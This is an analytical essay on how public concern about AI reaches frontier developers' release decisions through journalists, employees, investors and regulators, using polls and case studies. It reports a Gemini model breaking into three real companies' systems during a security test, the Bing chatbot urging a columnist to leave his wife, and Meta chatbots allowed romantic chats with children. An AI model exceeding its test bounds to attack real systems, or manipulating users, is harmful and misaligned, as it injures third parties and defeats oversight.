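# How public concern about AI reaches frontier developers' release decisions through regulators, legislators, investors, journalists and employees

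## Release decisions, public opinion and the routes between them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. When such a company finishes a model, it decides when to release it, to whom, in which countries and with which capabilities switched on. In the United States, where most of these companies have their headquarters, this release decision has so far been largely up to the company.

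About half of Americans now say that AI worries them more than it excites them, but hardly any of them have a direct say in what developers release. Their worry reaches a developer, if at all, through intermediaries: reporters, employees, shareholders, legislators and regulators. An intermediary is a person or body that can respond to public concern and can also affect what the developer does. How much each can influence a release depends on what the release consists of and what the developer stands to lose.

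### The parts of a release decision

Release timing is when people outside the company first get access, including any decision to postpone, suspend or cancel a launch. Release scope covers who gets access, where, and with what restrictions. A developer may give a model to a dozen vetted firms or to anyone who signs up. It may launch in the United States before the European Union. It may also ship the model with filters that block requests about topics such as breaking into computer networks, and lift them only for customers it has checked.

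The release decision that is hardest to undo is whether to publish the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can restrict access or switch the model off at any time. Once it publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, remove its refusals and share copies, which the developer cannot recall. Anyone who hopes to affect a release with published weights therefore has to act before publication, while a hosted model can still be changed or withdrawn afterwards.

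The large developers decide whether to release a model in broadly similar ways. During training and again near the end, staff and sometimes outside evaluators test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, finding and exploiting software flaws unaided, or doing the work of an AI researcher. They compare the results with the company's safety framework, its published rules on which safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. In the version OpenAI published in 2025, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders make the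 final decision. The developer often gives a small group access first and widens it later, so a single launch can involve several decisions over a period of weeks.

The company that wants to sell a model also writes the model's safety framework, and can rewrite it. In that same 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A framework is therefore closer to a public promise than to a law. The company faces consequences for breaking it only if somebody notices, objects and can act.

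### From concern to release

Public concern affects a release through an intermediary only if it changes what the intermediary does and that in turn changes the developer's plans. The route is no more likely to work than the less likely of these two steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newspaper has a 90% chance of taking up a public worry and, if it does, a 5% chance of shifting a launch. The route then works 4.5% of the time, and would work only 5% of the time even if the newspaper were certain to take up the worry. An insurer might be the reverse, able to make a launch difficult by refusing cover but with little reason to read opinion polls.

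Intermediaries also differ in the kind of leverage they hold. Some hold a veto, the power to forbid a release or order its withdrawal. They do not need to persuade the developer, which must comply or break the law even if waiting would lose it a fortune. Far more often, an intermediary can only make a release riskier by raising the prospect of a fine, a lawsuit, a hostile statute or a ruined reputation, and the developer remains free to launch despite those risks.

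Withdrawing an input means refusing the developer something it needs, such as labour, capital, insurance or a business partner. The harm depends on how quickly the developer can find a replacement, so losing the only firm that can supply enough computing power would be far more serious than losing one engineer. Disclosure, such as publishing an embarrassing test result, takes nothing from the developer directly, but it can lead a regulator, a court or a nervous investor to act.

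Much of this leverage takes effect before anyone uses it. A company may make an anticipatory concession, changing its plans to head off a law. Such concessions are real effects, but they are very hard to prove. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company postponed a launch because it feared a bill or because it needed to fix a bug, and the company may have reasons to prefer one explanation to the other.

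### When delay pays

Where nobody holds a veto, a developer that cares about money faces a fairly simple comparison. Let *m* be the margin (revenue less the cost of earning it) that it loses for each week of waiting, and *t* the number of weeks. Let *S* be the cost of a sanction, in a wide sense that takes in fines, lost lawsuits, hostile laws, cancelled contracts and walkouts. Let Δ*p* be the amount by which waiting lowers the probability of that sanction. Delay pays when

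Δ*p* × *S* > *m* × *t*

If delaying a release costs a developer a hypothetical $200 million a week, a four-week delay costs $800 million. The delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of a $10 billion sanction by 8 percentage points, for instance from 20% to 12%. For a $20 billion sanction, a reduction of 4 points is enough.

Δ*p* is the easiest term to misread because it measures a fall in probability, not the level. If a punitive law has a 90% chance of passing Congress whatever one company does, that company gains nothing by waiting. Industry-wide sanctions tend to be like this, since one firm's restraint barely changes the odds. Public anger at "AI" therefore gives a developer much less reason to hold back a particular model than anger about that model would, even if the general anger is far more widespread.

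Different intermediaries work on different terms:

- Journalists raise the chance that a careless launch comes to light, so that waiting to fix the fault now averts something. They act on Δ*p*.
- Legislators can raise *S* by writing larger penalties. They can raise Δ*p* too, if they let it be known that a bill's fate depends on how companies behave.
- Regulators who can fine a company act on both *S* and Δ*p*. Regulators who can forbid a release take the comparison out of the developer's hands.
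- Employees who threaten to leave over a launch add a cost that delay would avoid. In the formula their departure is a sanction, with its own *S* and its own Δ*p*.
- Investors can raise *S* by making the next round of funding dearer after a scandal. They can also push the other way, by punishing slow growth and so raising *m*.
- Insurers who exclude AI losses from a policy raise the part of *S* that the developer has to bear itself.
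- Business partners can do the same by making a contract conditional on safeguards, which adds the value of the contract to *S*.

The calculation should also include competitors. Customers who wait out a four-week delay still buy later, but others may switch to a rival and never come back. In that case, *m* is larger than the weekly accounts show.

The same arithmetic applies to narrowing a release, which often costs less than delaying it. Suppose that withholding one risky capability costs $20 million a week (again an invented figure) while the rest of the model sells as usual. Four weeks would cost $80 million, which is worth paying if it lowers the probability of the $10 billion sanction by at least 0.8 percentage points. A year would cost $1.04 billion and require a fall of more than 10 points. Developers under pressure are therefore likely to narrow a release more readily than they postpone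 it, and to want the restriction lifted once attention has moved elsewhere.

This rule is crude, because nobody at a developer knows Δ*p* to the nearest percentage point and the formula omits executives who hold a model back simply because they think it is dangerous. But it helps identify what public concern would have to change to affect a release decision.

### What people tell pollsters

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that drew their respondents at random, leaving out the many polls that anyone can sign up to answer. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% said they were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer.

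The share of people who view AI favourably depends heavily on the answers they can choose from. Quinnipiac asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm while 34% said good. In October, Ipsos asked for ABC News and the *Washington Post* whether AI was good or bad for society, and 57% said bad while 42% said good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Across the three questions, the favourable share ranges from 9% to 42%, while the unfavourable share stays between 52% and 57%. People without strong views tend to choose "good" when there is no middle option.

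The concern also predates 2026. Pew's "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021 (Tangermann, 2026, *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*) and 50% by September 2025, according to a compilation of polls (Alberto, 2026, *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*). The 2021 wording was slightly different, with a short definition and a reference to "computer programs". Most of the rise therefore came before the security incidents and public warnings of summer 2026. Jobs seem to be a large part of the concern. In the 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next two decades, and 5% expected it to increase the number.

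Survey questions about the pace of AI development are more relevant to releases. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found in late September that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, while 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Majorities in both parties thought it was too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

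Support appears to fall as the proposal gets stricter. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would not, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. In the same month, Public First conducted a poll for Politico in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France about pausing work on more powerful systems. According to irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian outlet, between 45.1% and 50.8% of respondents in each country supported a pause, and between 30.6% and 39.8% preferred to continue. Consistent with this pattern, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes its own September poll as showing a wish to slow development but not stop it. The polls come from different pollsters with different samples, so the decline from 64% to 55%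 to about half is only suggestive.

| Poll | Fieldwork, 2026 | Sample | What respondents chose between | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 US adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life, more excited than concerned, or a middle answer | Roser |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | Over 2,000 in each of six countries, ±2.2 points | AI is advanced enough and further development needs a pause, or work on stronger models should go on | irtafax |
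| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 US adults, online, ±3 points | Slowing AI development would be a good thing or a bad thing | The Straits Times |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults, ±2.9 points | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | Labow |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 US adults | AI is good or bad for society | Roser |

In a Public First poll of 2,035 American adults that Politico published in May, 44% said AI was developing too quickly, 20 points lower than in the AP-NORC poll four months later. The summer's events or differences in the answer options may explain the gap, but the two polls alone aren't enough to tell which.

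Poll questions about extinction call for the most caution. In September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% said very and 35% somewhat. Roser fairly takes the total of 73% to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists, but "could potentially" includes even unlikely threats. When Ipsos asked in October how high the risk of human extinction from AI was, 33% called it high. In the six-country poll, an average of 12% thought humanity's destruction almost certain. Many more people therefore worry about extinction than expect it.

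None of these questions is about whether a company should withhold a given model or which users should get it. The closest result is the Reuters and Ipsos finding that 73% worry that AI companies are not doing enough to prevent serious harm, which is a judgement on the companies' general conduct. A legislator or director who wanted to know what the public thinks of a particular launch would have to infer it.

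### Why 64% need not change a vote

Salience is how much an issue influences people when they vote, buy or protest, as distinct from the opinions they give pollsters when asked about it. A person can sincerely think AI is moving too fast and never act on that belief.

When Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without offering a list, about 1% name computers or technology, compared with 26% who name the government and 17% who name the cost of living. These figures come from its *Most Important Problem* series, with readings up to September 2026, which has no separate category for AI. Other surveys find more concern, and it grows when people don't have to choose AI over other issues. In an October NBC News poll, 3% of voters chose AI data centers, the large computing sites that train and run models, as the top issue. In a September survey for the polling group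 Navigator Research, 16% named AI as a policy priority, which Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, found was far behind jobs and the cost of living. AP-NORC had registered voters rate possible tasks for the next Congress, which let them rate several highly. About 4 in 10 gave high priority to new laws on AI and about 8 in 10 to the cost of living, according to Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*.

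How people voted in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 is some evidence that the public is not completely indifferent. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts 41 local ballot measures on data centers, most proposing bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning, and the side opposed to data centers won all but two. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters told exit pollsters that AI data centers were a major factor in their vote.

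This is weaker evidence than the headline in the libertarian magazine Reason suggests. It is also easy for voters to call an issue "a major factor". When they had to pick a single top issue from a list, they put the economy first and the state of democracy second, according to the CBS News (2026) exit poll. Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason's explanation is that candidates of all kinds had turned against data centers, which left Democrats little to distinguish themselves by. That may well be right, and if so it shows how an issue can be popular and still fail to move votes between parties. The clearest sign is that most Republicans in the CBS exit poll also opposed a data center in their area, but they still voted predominantly for Republicans.

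AI more broadly has the same problem. Voters who think development is too fast can vote on that view only if they can see that one candidate would slow it and the opponent wouldn't. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats to do a better job on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Voters also weigh other issues, such as grocery prices and the war with Iran, so someone can be among the 64% for years without any politician gaining or losing by it.

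An issue can affect a close election even when few voters treat it as a priority. In a race decided by two points, if 3% of voters cared about one issue above all others and would cross party lines over it, they would count for more than a majority that merely agreed with them. AI's salience is also rising. The share of Navigator survey respondents who named it as a policy priority more than doubled between December 2025 and September 2026. One bad accident could raise it much further, and an intermediary who thinks ahead will allow for that.

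The ballot measures affected data centers. Voters care about data centers largely because they fear higher electricity prices, and a town can refuse a building permit, but nobody can vote on a model. Blocking data centers reduces the computing power available to developers, but it works over years and affects future capacity. A town's ban on a new data center doesn't stop a developer from selling a model that has already finished training.

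### Why customers press so little

Customers seem to be an exception, because they deal with the developer directly and can stop paying it. If they refused to buy a model they thought unsafe, the developer would lose less by waiting, which would lower *m* in the decision rule.

So far, dislike of AI has not led people to stop using it. Boudreau found that opinion of AI fell sharply in the nine months to September 2026, but a majority in the same survey used it at least once a day. A Gallup survey of people aged 14 to 29 that Alberto lists shows that excitement about AI fell 14 points in a year while use held steady. The October Ipsos poll suggests a reason, since 57% thought AI was bad for society but 50% thought it was good for them personally and 49% bad. Someone who benefits from AI personally and shares its harms with 300 million others has little reason to be the only one who gives it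 up.

The people who worry about AI are often not the ones who pay for it. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and software developers, and most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it, so they have no subscription to cancel. A firm that has built a frontier model into its products will consider price, reliability and capability well before public opinion.

The QuitGPT campaign of early 2026, a boycott of some size, urged people to drop ChatGPT, at first over a donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political committee supporting Donald Trump, and later over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Neither grievance concerned the date or scope of a model's release. People who cancelled could also move to Anthropic's Claude, which would send their money to another frontier developer. A boycott over a release is also hard to time, because an unreleased model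 has no customers who could stop buying it. Only people paying for the previous model could cancel, and many of them are waiting for the new one.

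## Journalists: disclosure and reputational cost

Journalists hold no veto over a release. Their leverage comes from publishing faults that a company would rather have fixed quietly or left alone.

Once a model is available, even in a limited preview, a reporter or anyone else with access can look for faults by using it. Before then, hardly anyone outside the company and its contracted testers knows what the model does, so a reporter needs an employee or tester to talk or hand over a document. Journalists therefore depend most on inside sources while the company could still postpone the launch.

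The reporter then normally asks the company for comment, which alerts it to the story and may give it days or weeks to correct the fault, disclose it on its own terms or prepare a denial. After publication, the company can no longer avoid exposure, but it can still try to avoid what might follow. It can make a change at once, or wait to see whether anyone with more power takes up the story, such as a senator who opens an inquiry or a state attorney general who sues.

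Coverage also affects how important people think an issue is, which communication researchers call agenda-setting. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the effect in 1972, after finding that undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, ranked the issues of the 1968 presidential campaign in almost the same order as the news media had. Coverage of a dangerous model may therefore make people see AI as a more important issue, even if it does little to change their opinion of AI.

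Public concern also influences journalists, since editors have a reason to pay for months of reporting on AI when their readers are worried about it. But each of the stories below also needed evidence, which came from a leaked document, a reporter's own session with a chatbot or an incident that somebody else had already discovered.

### When coverage wins concessions

The best evidence on whether coverage changes companies' behavior comes from boycotts. The sociologist Brayden King (2008) used newspaper reports of corporate boycotts in the United States from 1990 to 2005 to study why some targets gave in and others didn't. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received heavy media attention. The effect was larger if the company's reputation had recently declined, and falling sales also made a concession more likely. King concluded that boycotts work mainly by damaging reputations.

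Boycotts won concessions fairly often. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011) cites estimates, including King's own, that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. Kellogg Insight reports a different count, in which companies gave in to about 22% of 210 boycotts.

King's 2011 study also measured how coverage affected the targets' share prices. It covered 133 boycotts of publicly traded companies, each reported by at least one of five national newspapers, and analyzed 177 boycotted firms. King compared how each firm's share price moved over two days with his estimate of how it would normally have moved with the market. He excluded cases in which other important company news, such as an earnings announcement, fell in the same two days. Share prices fell by an average of half a percent after a boycott's announcement and by about 0.7% for each day of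 national coverage, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). For a hypothetical company worth $500 billion, 0.7% is $3.5 billion. However, this is a paper loss to shareholders, and it enters the decision rule only as far as managers care about the share price or need to sell more shares.

Even the most heavily covered boycotts in this study received very little coverage by today's standards. None had more than six further articles across the five newspapers in the six months after the first reports. Reputation mattered here too. Firms that ranked high on *Fortune* magazine's list of admired companies drew 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones. King advised such firms to concede early.

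These results probably overstate how much coverage can affect a model release. The sample leaves out boycotts that no national newspaper covered, and those presumably won fewer concessions. Good organisation might also help a campaign both attract reporters and win concessions, in which case the coverage itself had less effect than the results suggest. But King counted articles only up to the concession, so stories about a company giving in don't inflate the count.

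A bigger difference is the cost of conceding. In one of King's examples, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota in 2001 over an advertisement that it considered racist. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses. Withdrawing an advertisement costs a carmaker very little, but a frontier developer may lose far more by postponing a launch. A boycott also comes with a demand, so the company knows what would end it, whereas a news story about a dangerous model often includes no demand.

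### Instagram Kids

Facebook (now Meta) was planning a version of Instagram for children aged 10 to 12 when BuzzFeed News published a leak about it in March 2021. Advocacy groups and politicians objected, and in May 44 attorneys general urged the company to scrap the plan (Tubefilter, 2021), but Facebook continued with it.

On 14 September the *Wall Street Journal* published internal research on Instagram and teenagers in a series called the Facebook Files. In one finding, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The documents came from Frances Haugen, a former product manager who had copied them before leaving. Senators announced an investigation, and on 27 September the company paused Instagram Kids, its planned app for children. In *Pausing 'Instagram Kids' and Building Parental Supervision Tools*, Instagram's head, Mosseri (2021),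 disputed the *Journal*'s account of the research and denied that the pause was an admission that the app was a bad idea.

Facebook therefore delayed a release 13 days after the story, having resisted for six months. PetaPixel's *Facebook is 'Pausing' Development of Instagram for Kids* (2021) reports that Senator Edward Markey called the pause "insufficient" the same day. The company has kept to the pause, and in August 2026 Meta still required users to be at least 13.

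The company gave up hardly any immediate revenue by pausing the app, which had no users yet and wasn't going to carry advertising. For the existing Instagram, by contrast, it announced an opt-in feature in December 2021, the day before Mosseri testified to the Senate. The feature, Take a Break, showed teenagers who switched it on a prompt to interrupt long sessions (Gokmen, 2026, *Instagram CEO denies hiding data on platform's impact on teens*). At one point only 1.8% of teenagers used it. Meta made it the default for teenagers in late 2024, after a group of states had sued (KERA News, 2026, *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta in child safety*).

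Meta agreed to much firmer limits in August 2026, during a trial in which it faced up to $200 billion in damages, according to Gokmen. It settled with 48 states for $18 billion and accepted a two-hour daily limit for under-18s and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. (AsiaOne, *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, 2026). The first change took effect in December, when Instagram let American teenagers opt out of its recommendation algorithm (Hutchinson, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*, 2026). Teenagers have to opt out themselves, and Take a Break had the same weakness.

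Halting the unreleased app took two weeks, while getting binding limits on the released one took nearly five years. KERA News links the wave of lawsuits to studies and public health advisories, so those limits can't be credited to the *Journal*'s reporting alone.

### The Bing chatbot

Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, running on a model from OpenAI. Reporters could talk to it themselves, so they didn't need leaks to report on how it behaved. On 16 February the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Other reporters and users had published strange or hostile replies from the chatbot that week.

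The next day Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges and each user to 50 exchanges a day. This narrowed the chatbot's scope, since people kept their access but lost the long conversations in which it behaved worst. The limits also disrupted little use. Microsoft said that most people found their answers within five exchanges and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

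Microsoft began loosening the restriction within four days, raising the limit to six exchanges per conversation and 60 a day. By June the limit was 30 per conversation. Microsoft had meanwhile been adjusting the chatbot, so a looser limit didn't necessarily bring the old fault back. Still, a front-page embarrassment had led Microsoft to restrict only one feature of the launch, for a few months.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

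Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters report of 14 August 2025, describes an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) described the document as a leaked set of standards more than 200 pages long and said that few others explain so well how such systems are meant to behave. An outsider could have caught a chatbot flirting with a child without the document, but would have needed it to know that company policy permitted this.

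Meta made its first concession before publication. It told Reuters that it had removed the passages on romantic role-play with children after the reporters asked about them. On 15 August, Senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, ordered the company to preserve its records for an inquiry and complained that it had retracted the rules only after they came to light.

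Meta then narrowed what teenagers could do with its chatbots. At the end of August it said it was training them not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers and would limit which AI characters teenagers could use. In October it introduced a new standard, based on film ratings for ages 13 and over, for teenagers' accounts in four countries, and in May 2026 began extending it to Japan. MarkeZine's *Instagramのティーンアカウントを刷新、新たなコンテンツ基準を日本でも提供開始* (2026) reports that the standard also covers the chatbots' replies. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to all its AI characters until a new version was ready.

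Meta's chatbot restrictions grew over the nine months after the story, unlike Microsoft's, but they applied only to minors.

An earlier warning had achieved much less. Senator Markey wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about Meta's chatbots in September 2023, but his letter had no leaked document to support it. When he wrote again after the Reuters report, he complained that Meta had still not addressed serious questions about young people's mental health. The two letters also differed in timing, since Meta's chatbots were brand new in 2023 and far fewer teenagers had used them. Still, the comparison suggests that a senator's concern has more influence when a reporter has supplied the evidence.

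### A breach that Google had not announced

In May 2026, during a test of its hacking ability, a Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies. Irregular, the security firm running the test, had mistakenly left the model with internet access, and the fictional target shared its name with a real business. The model guessed passwords in one case and used login details found in public online repositories in the other two. Irregular told Google at the end of July, but Google made nothing public until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about the breaches in mid-September, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September.

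By then three rivals had disclosed their own breaches: OpenAI on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July and Meta on 5 August, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google argued that its case didn't require disclosure because the model had stopped by itself and done no harm. The newspaper's questions made the case public, but the government may already have known, since Google had informed the three businesses and federal authorities, as Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports.

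There is no sign that Google delayed, restricted or withdrew a model as a result. Google didn't say which version of Gemini was involved, so critics had no particular release to object to. The immediate fault lay in the test, and ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular said it had fixed all known problems on its side weeks earlier. Google could therefore treat the matter as closed. Jack Cable, who runs the security start-up Corridor, disagreed and told the *Journal* that the underlying problem was models carrying out real attacks outside their bounds.

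The disclosure may have added to the general alarm, but its influence is easy to exaggerate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a call for an industry-wide slowdown several days before Google confirmed anything, yet Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* includes Google's case in the series of breaches that prompted his call.

### Would the companies have acted anyway?

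A sceptic could reply that the press mostly reports decisions that companies have already made. OpenAI's halt to GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 seems to fit, since KTVU attributes it to concerns among the company's own researchers. The Bing limits also partly fit. On 15 February 2023, a day before Roose's column, Microsoft wrote that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the chatbot, and its engineers may already have been planning a cap.

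The other three cases are harder to explain this way, because the companies had known about the problem or the objections for some time and acted only once reporters were involved. Facebook had resisted objections from 44 attorneys general for four months before the *Journal*'s series. Google had kept the breaches quiet for about seven weeks, then confirmed them within days of the newspaper's questions. Meta said that it removed the passages on children after Reuters contacted it, which is probably the strongest evidence outsiders will get that reporters prompted the change.

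Instagram Kids is the least certain of the three cases, because the senators' investigation also came before the pause (EPIC, *Facebook Pauses Development of "Instagram Kids"*, 2021). Facebook may have feared Congress more than the *Journal*. But the senators were reacting to the *Journal*'s documents, so the reporting would still have mattered, though less directly.

The confirmed effects of news stories in these cases are a paused children's app, tighter rules for minors and a belated disclosure. A temporary cap on conversation length was probably another. None of the cases shows a developer postponing a frontier model because of a news story.

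### Alarming stories as advertising

News coverage of a model breaking into three companies also publicises the model's hacking ability, so a developer that wants to impress investors or sell security software might not mind it. Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, came close to endorsing the model when she said of the Gemini incident that "the model acted appropriately". That same week OpenAI published six previously undisclosed examples of misbehaviour by its models, along with a new framework for reporting incidents. OpenAI may have been acting out of candour or trying to get ahead of reporters, but either way it apparently thought it could withstand the publicity.

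Yet if such stories were good advertising, Google would have had little reason to wait until a newspaper called. The effect depends largely on what the story reveals. Evidence that a model is powerful can attract customers even when it frightens everybody else, but learning that Meta's rules let chatbots flirt with children gave customers no reason to choose Meta. A business might also hesitate to give a model access to its network after reading that the model had got into someone else's. The publicity objection is therefore a good reason to expect stories about dangerous capability to put less pressure on developers than stories about carelessness, especially where children are involved.

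### How long attention lasts

King has doubts about how well coverage works now that so many campaigns compete for it. In 2017 he told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that companies might do better to "wait it out", since a boycott could be in the news one day and gone the next. An AI developer can likewise restrict a model only until attention moves on, much as Microsoft did with Bing.

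Reporters can make it harder for a company to wait out bad coverage by publishing further disclosures. In November 2025, Reuters published another set of internal Meta documents, on advertising for scams, work recognised in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. A lawsuit or an inquiry can also keep the facts in public view long after they leave the front pages, as Meta's trial did in 2026.

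That reply works well when the complaint is about a product that stays on the market for years, as Instagram has. It works less well for a single AI model, because frontier developers replace their models every few months. A case that took as long as Instagram's would end with limits on a model that hardly anyone still used.

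## Employees: protest, refusal and resignation

Employees who give documents to reporters can also press the company directly, before anyone outside has seen the model. Few people know how to train or test a frontier model, so those who do are expensive to lose. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a November 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, values a good researcher at tens of millions of dollars.

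Suppose a dozen researchers, each worth $50 million to the developer, will certainly leave over a launch and certainly stay if the company waits. Losing them would cost $600 million, which justifies a delay of up to three weeks if each week costs $200 million, the invented figure used earlier. If only one researcher would leave, the loss would justify a delay of less than two days.

Employees also run the safety tests that leaders rely on when deciding whether to release a model. A tester who refuses to agree that a model meets the safety framework usually can't stop the launch, but the refusal leaves a record that a court or a reporter may find later. Leaders can still rush the tests. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

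In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. A believable threat to leave makes a complaint more persuasive. But exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most tend to go first and those who remain complain less. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, published in May 2024, counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left the company, some because OpenAI fired them. One of the eight was Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on how to control future, more capable systems. He now works for Anthropic, another frontier developer.

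### Whose concern employees carry

Employees who object to a release because of something they saw in a test may affect the decision, but if they would have objected without public concern, their influence isn't an effect of that concern.

In 2026 most of the employees who objected seem to have acted on what they saw at work. Polls suggest that the public worries a great deal about jobs, whereas the staff letter of July 2026 was about AI systems taking over AI research. Three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October had been objecting to new model designs whose reasoning people can't read, which pollsters have no reason to ask about. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, thinks that attitudes among the laboratory staff he knows began to shift in June because of what internal tests showed. This is only one person's impression,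 but it is consistent with the letter and the researchers' objections.

The public can still influence employees indirectly. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that developers fear their staff will conclude that they work for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. Friends, relatives and newspapers all influence whether staff reach that conclusion. A researcher with a purely technical objection may therefore be more willing to voice it because people outside the company share the unease.

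Employees can also spread concern to the public. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, his post received more than 115 million views in about a day. Whatever its effect on the company, far more members of the public probably learned about the danger from the post than had ever raised it with him.

### Project Maven

The industry's best-known successful employee protest was about a customer, and so about the scope of release. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to use machine learning to identify vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage, and Google joined as a subcontractor. Most Google employees learned of the work only in early 2018, and Gizmodo made it public that March.

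Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and to publish a policy that Google would never build warfare technology. They also wrote that Google was already struggling to keep people's trust amid fears of weaponised AI, so they were passing on a public concern, or at least using one as an argument. About 3,100 had signed when the *New York Times* reported on the letter in early April, and more than 4,000 by mid-May, or roughly 5% of some 85,000 employees. About a dozen resigned, several complaining that executives no longer listened to objections.

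On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company wouldn't renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and two broader kinds of harmful use. But he added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas.

The employees won most of what they asked for within about three months, and Google gave up little revenue. Greene had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million. Internal emails later showed hopes of up to $250 million a year, but even that was about 0.2% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company. The Pentagon continued the work with other contractors. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It cited the new principles, but also said that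 it lacked some required security certifications, so the employees' protest was only part of the reason.

The promise lasted nearly seven years, longer than any concession in the news stories above. Google removed the list of forbidden uses in February 2025, and its executives cited global competition over AI. HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* describes further employee protests. In April 2024, workers held sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google fired about 28 people that week, saying they had disrupted its offices; the protesters put the total at about 50. In April 2026, Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon. Sofia Liguori, an engineer at its DeepMind laboratory in London, had helped organise a demonstration against military work that February, and she stopped work in protest the day after the announcement. There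 is no sign that Google gave up the contract. Liguori resigned in October and said afterwards, "We should have gone on strike this year."

Since 2018, Google had shown that it would dismiss protesters, and military work had become a market in which its rivals competed. Staff were also divided. Liguori herself said many colleagues accepted the argument that the West must defend itself against Russia and China.

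### The OpenAI board crisis

Far more employees joined the revolt at OpenAI in November 2023, which was in support of the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company had dismissed him on 17 November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it.

Three days later, employees threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, or 95% according to Transformer. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. According to Transformer, Leike and three others known for their safety concerns appear not to have signed, though Leike separately called on the board to resign.

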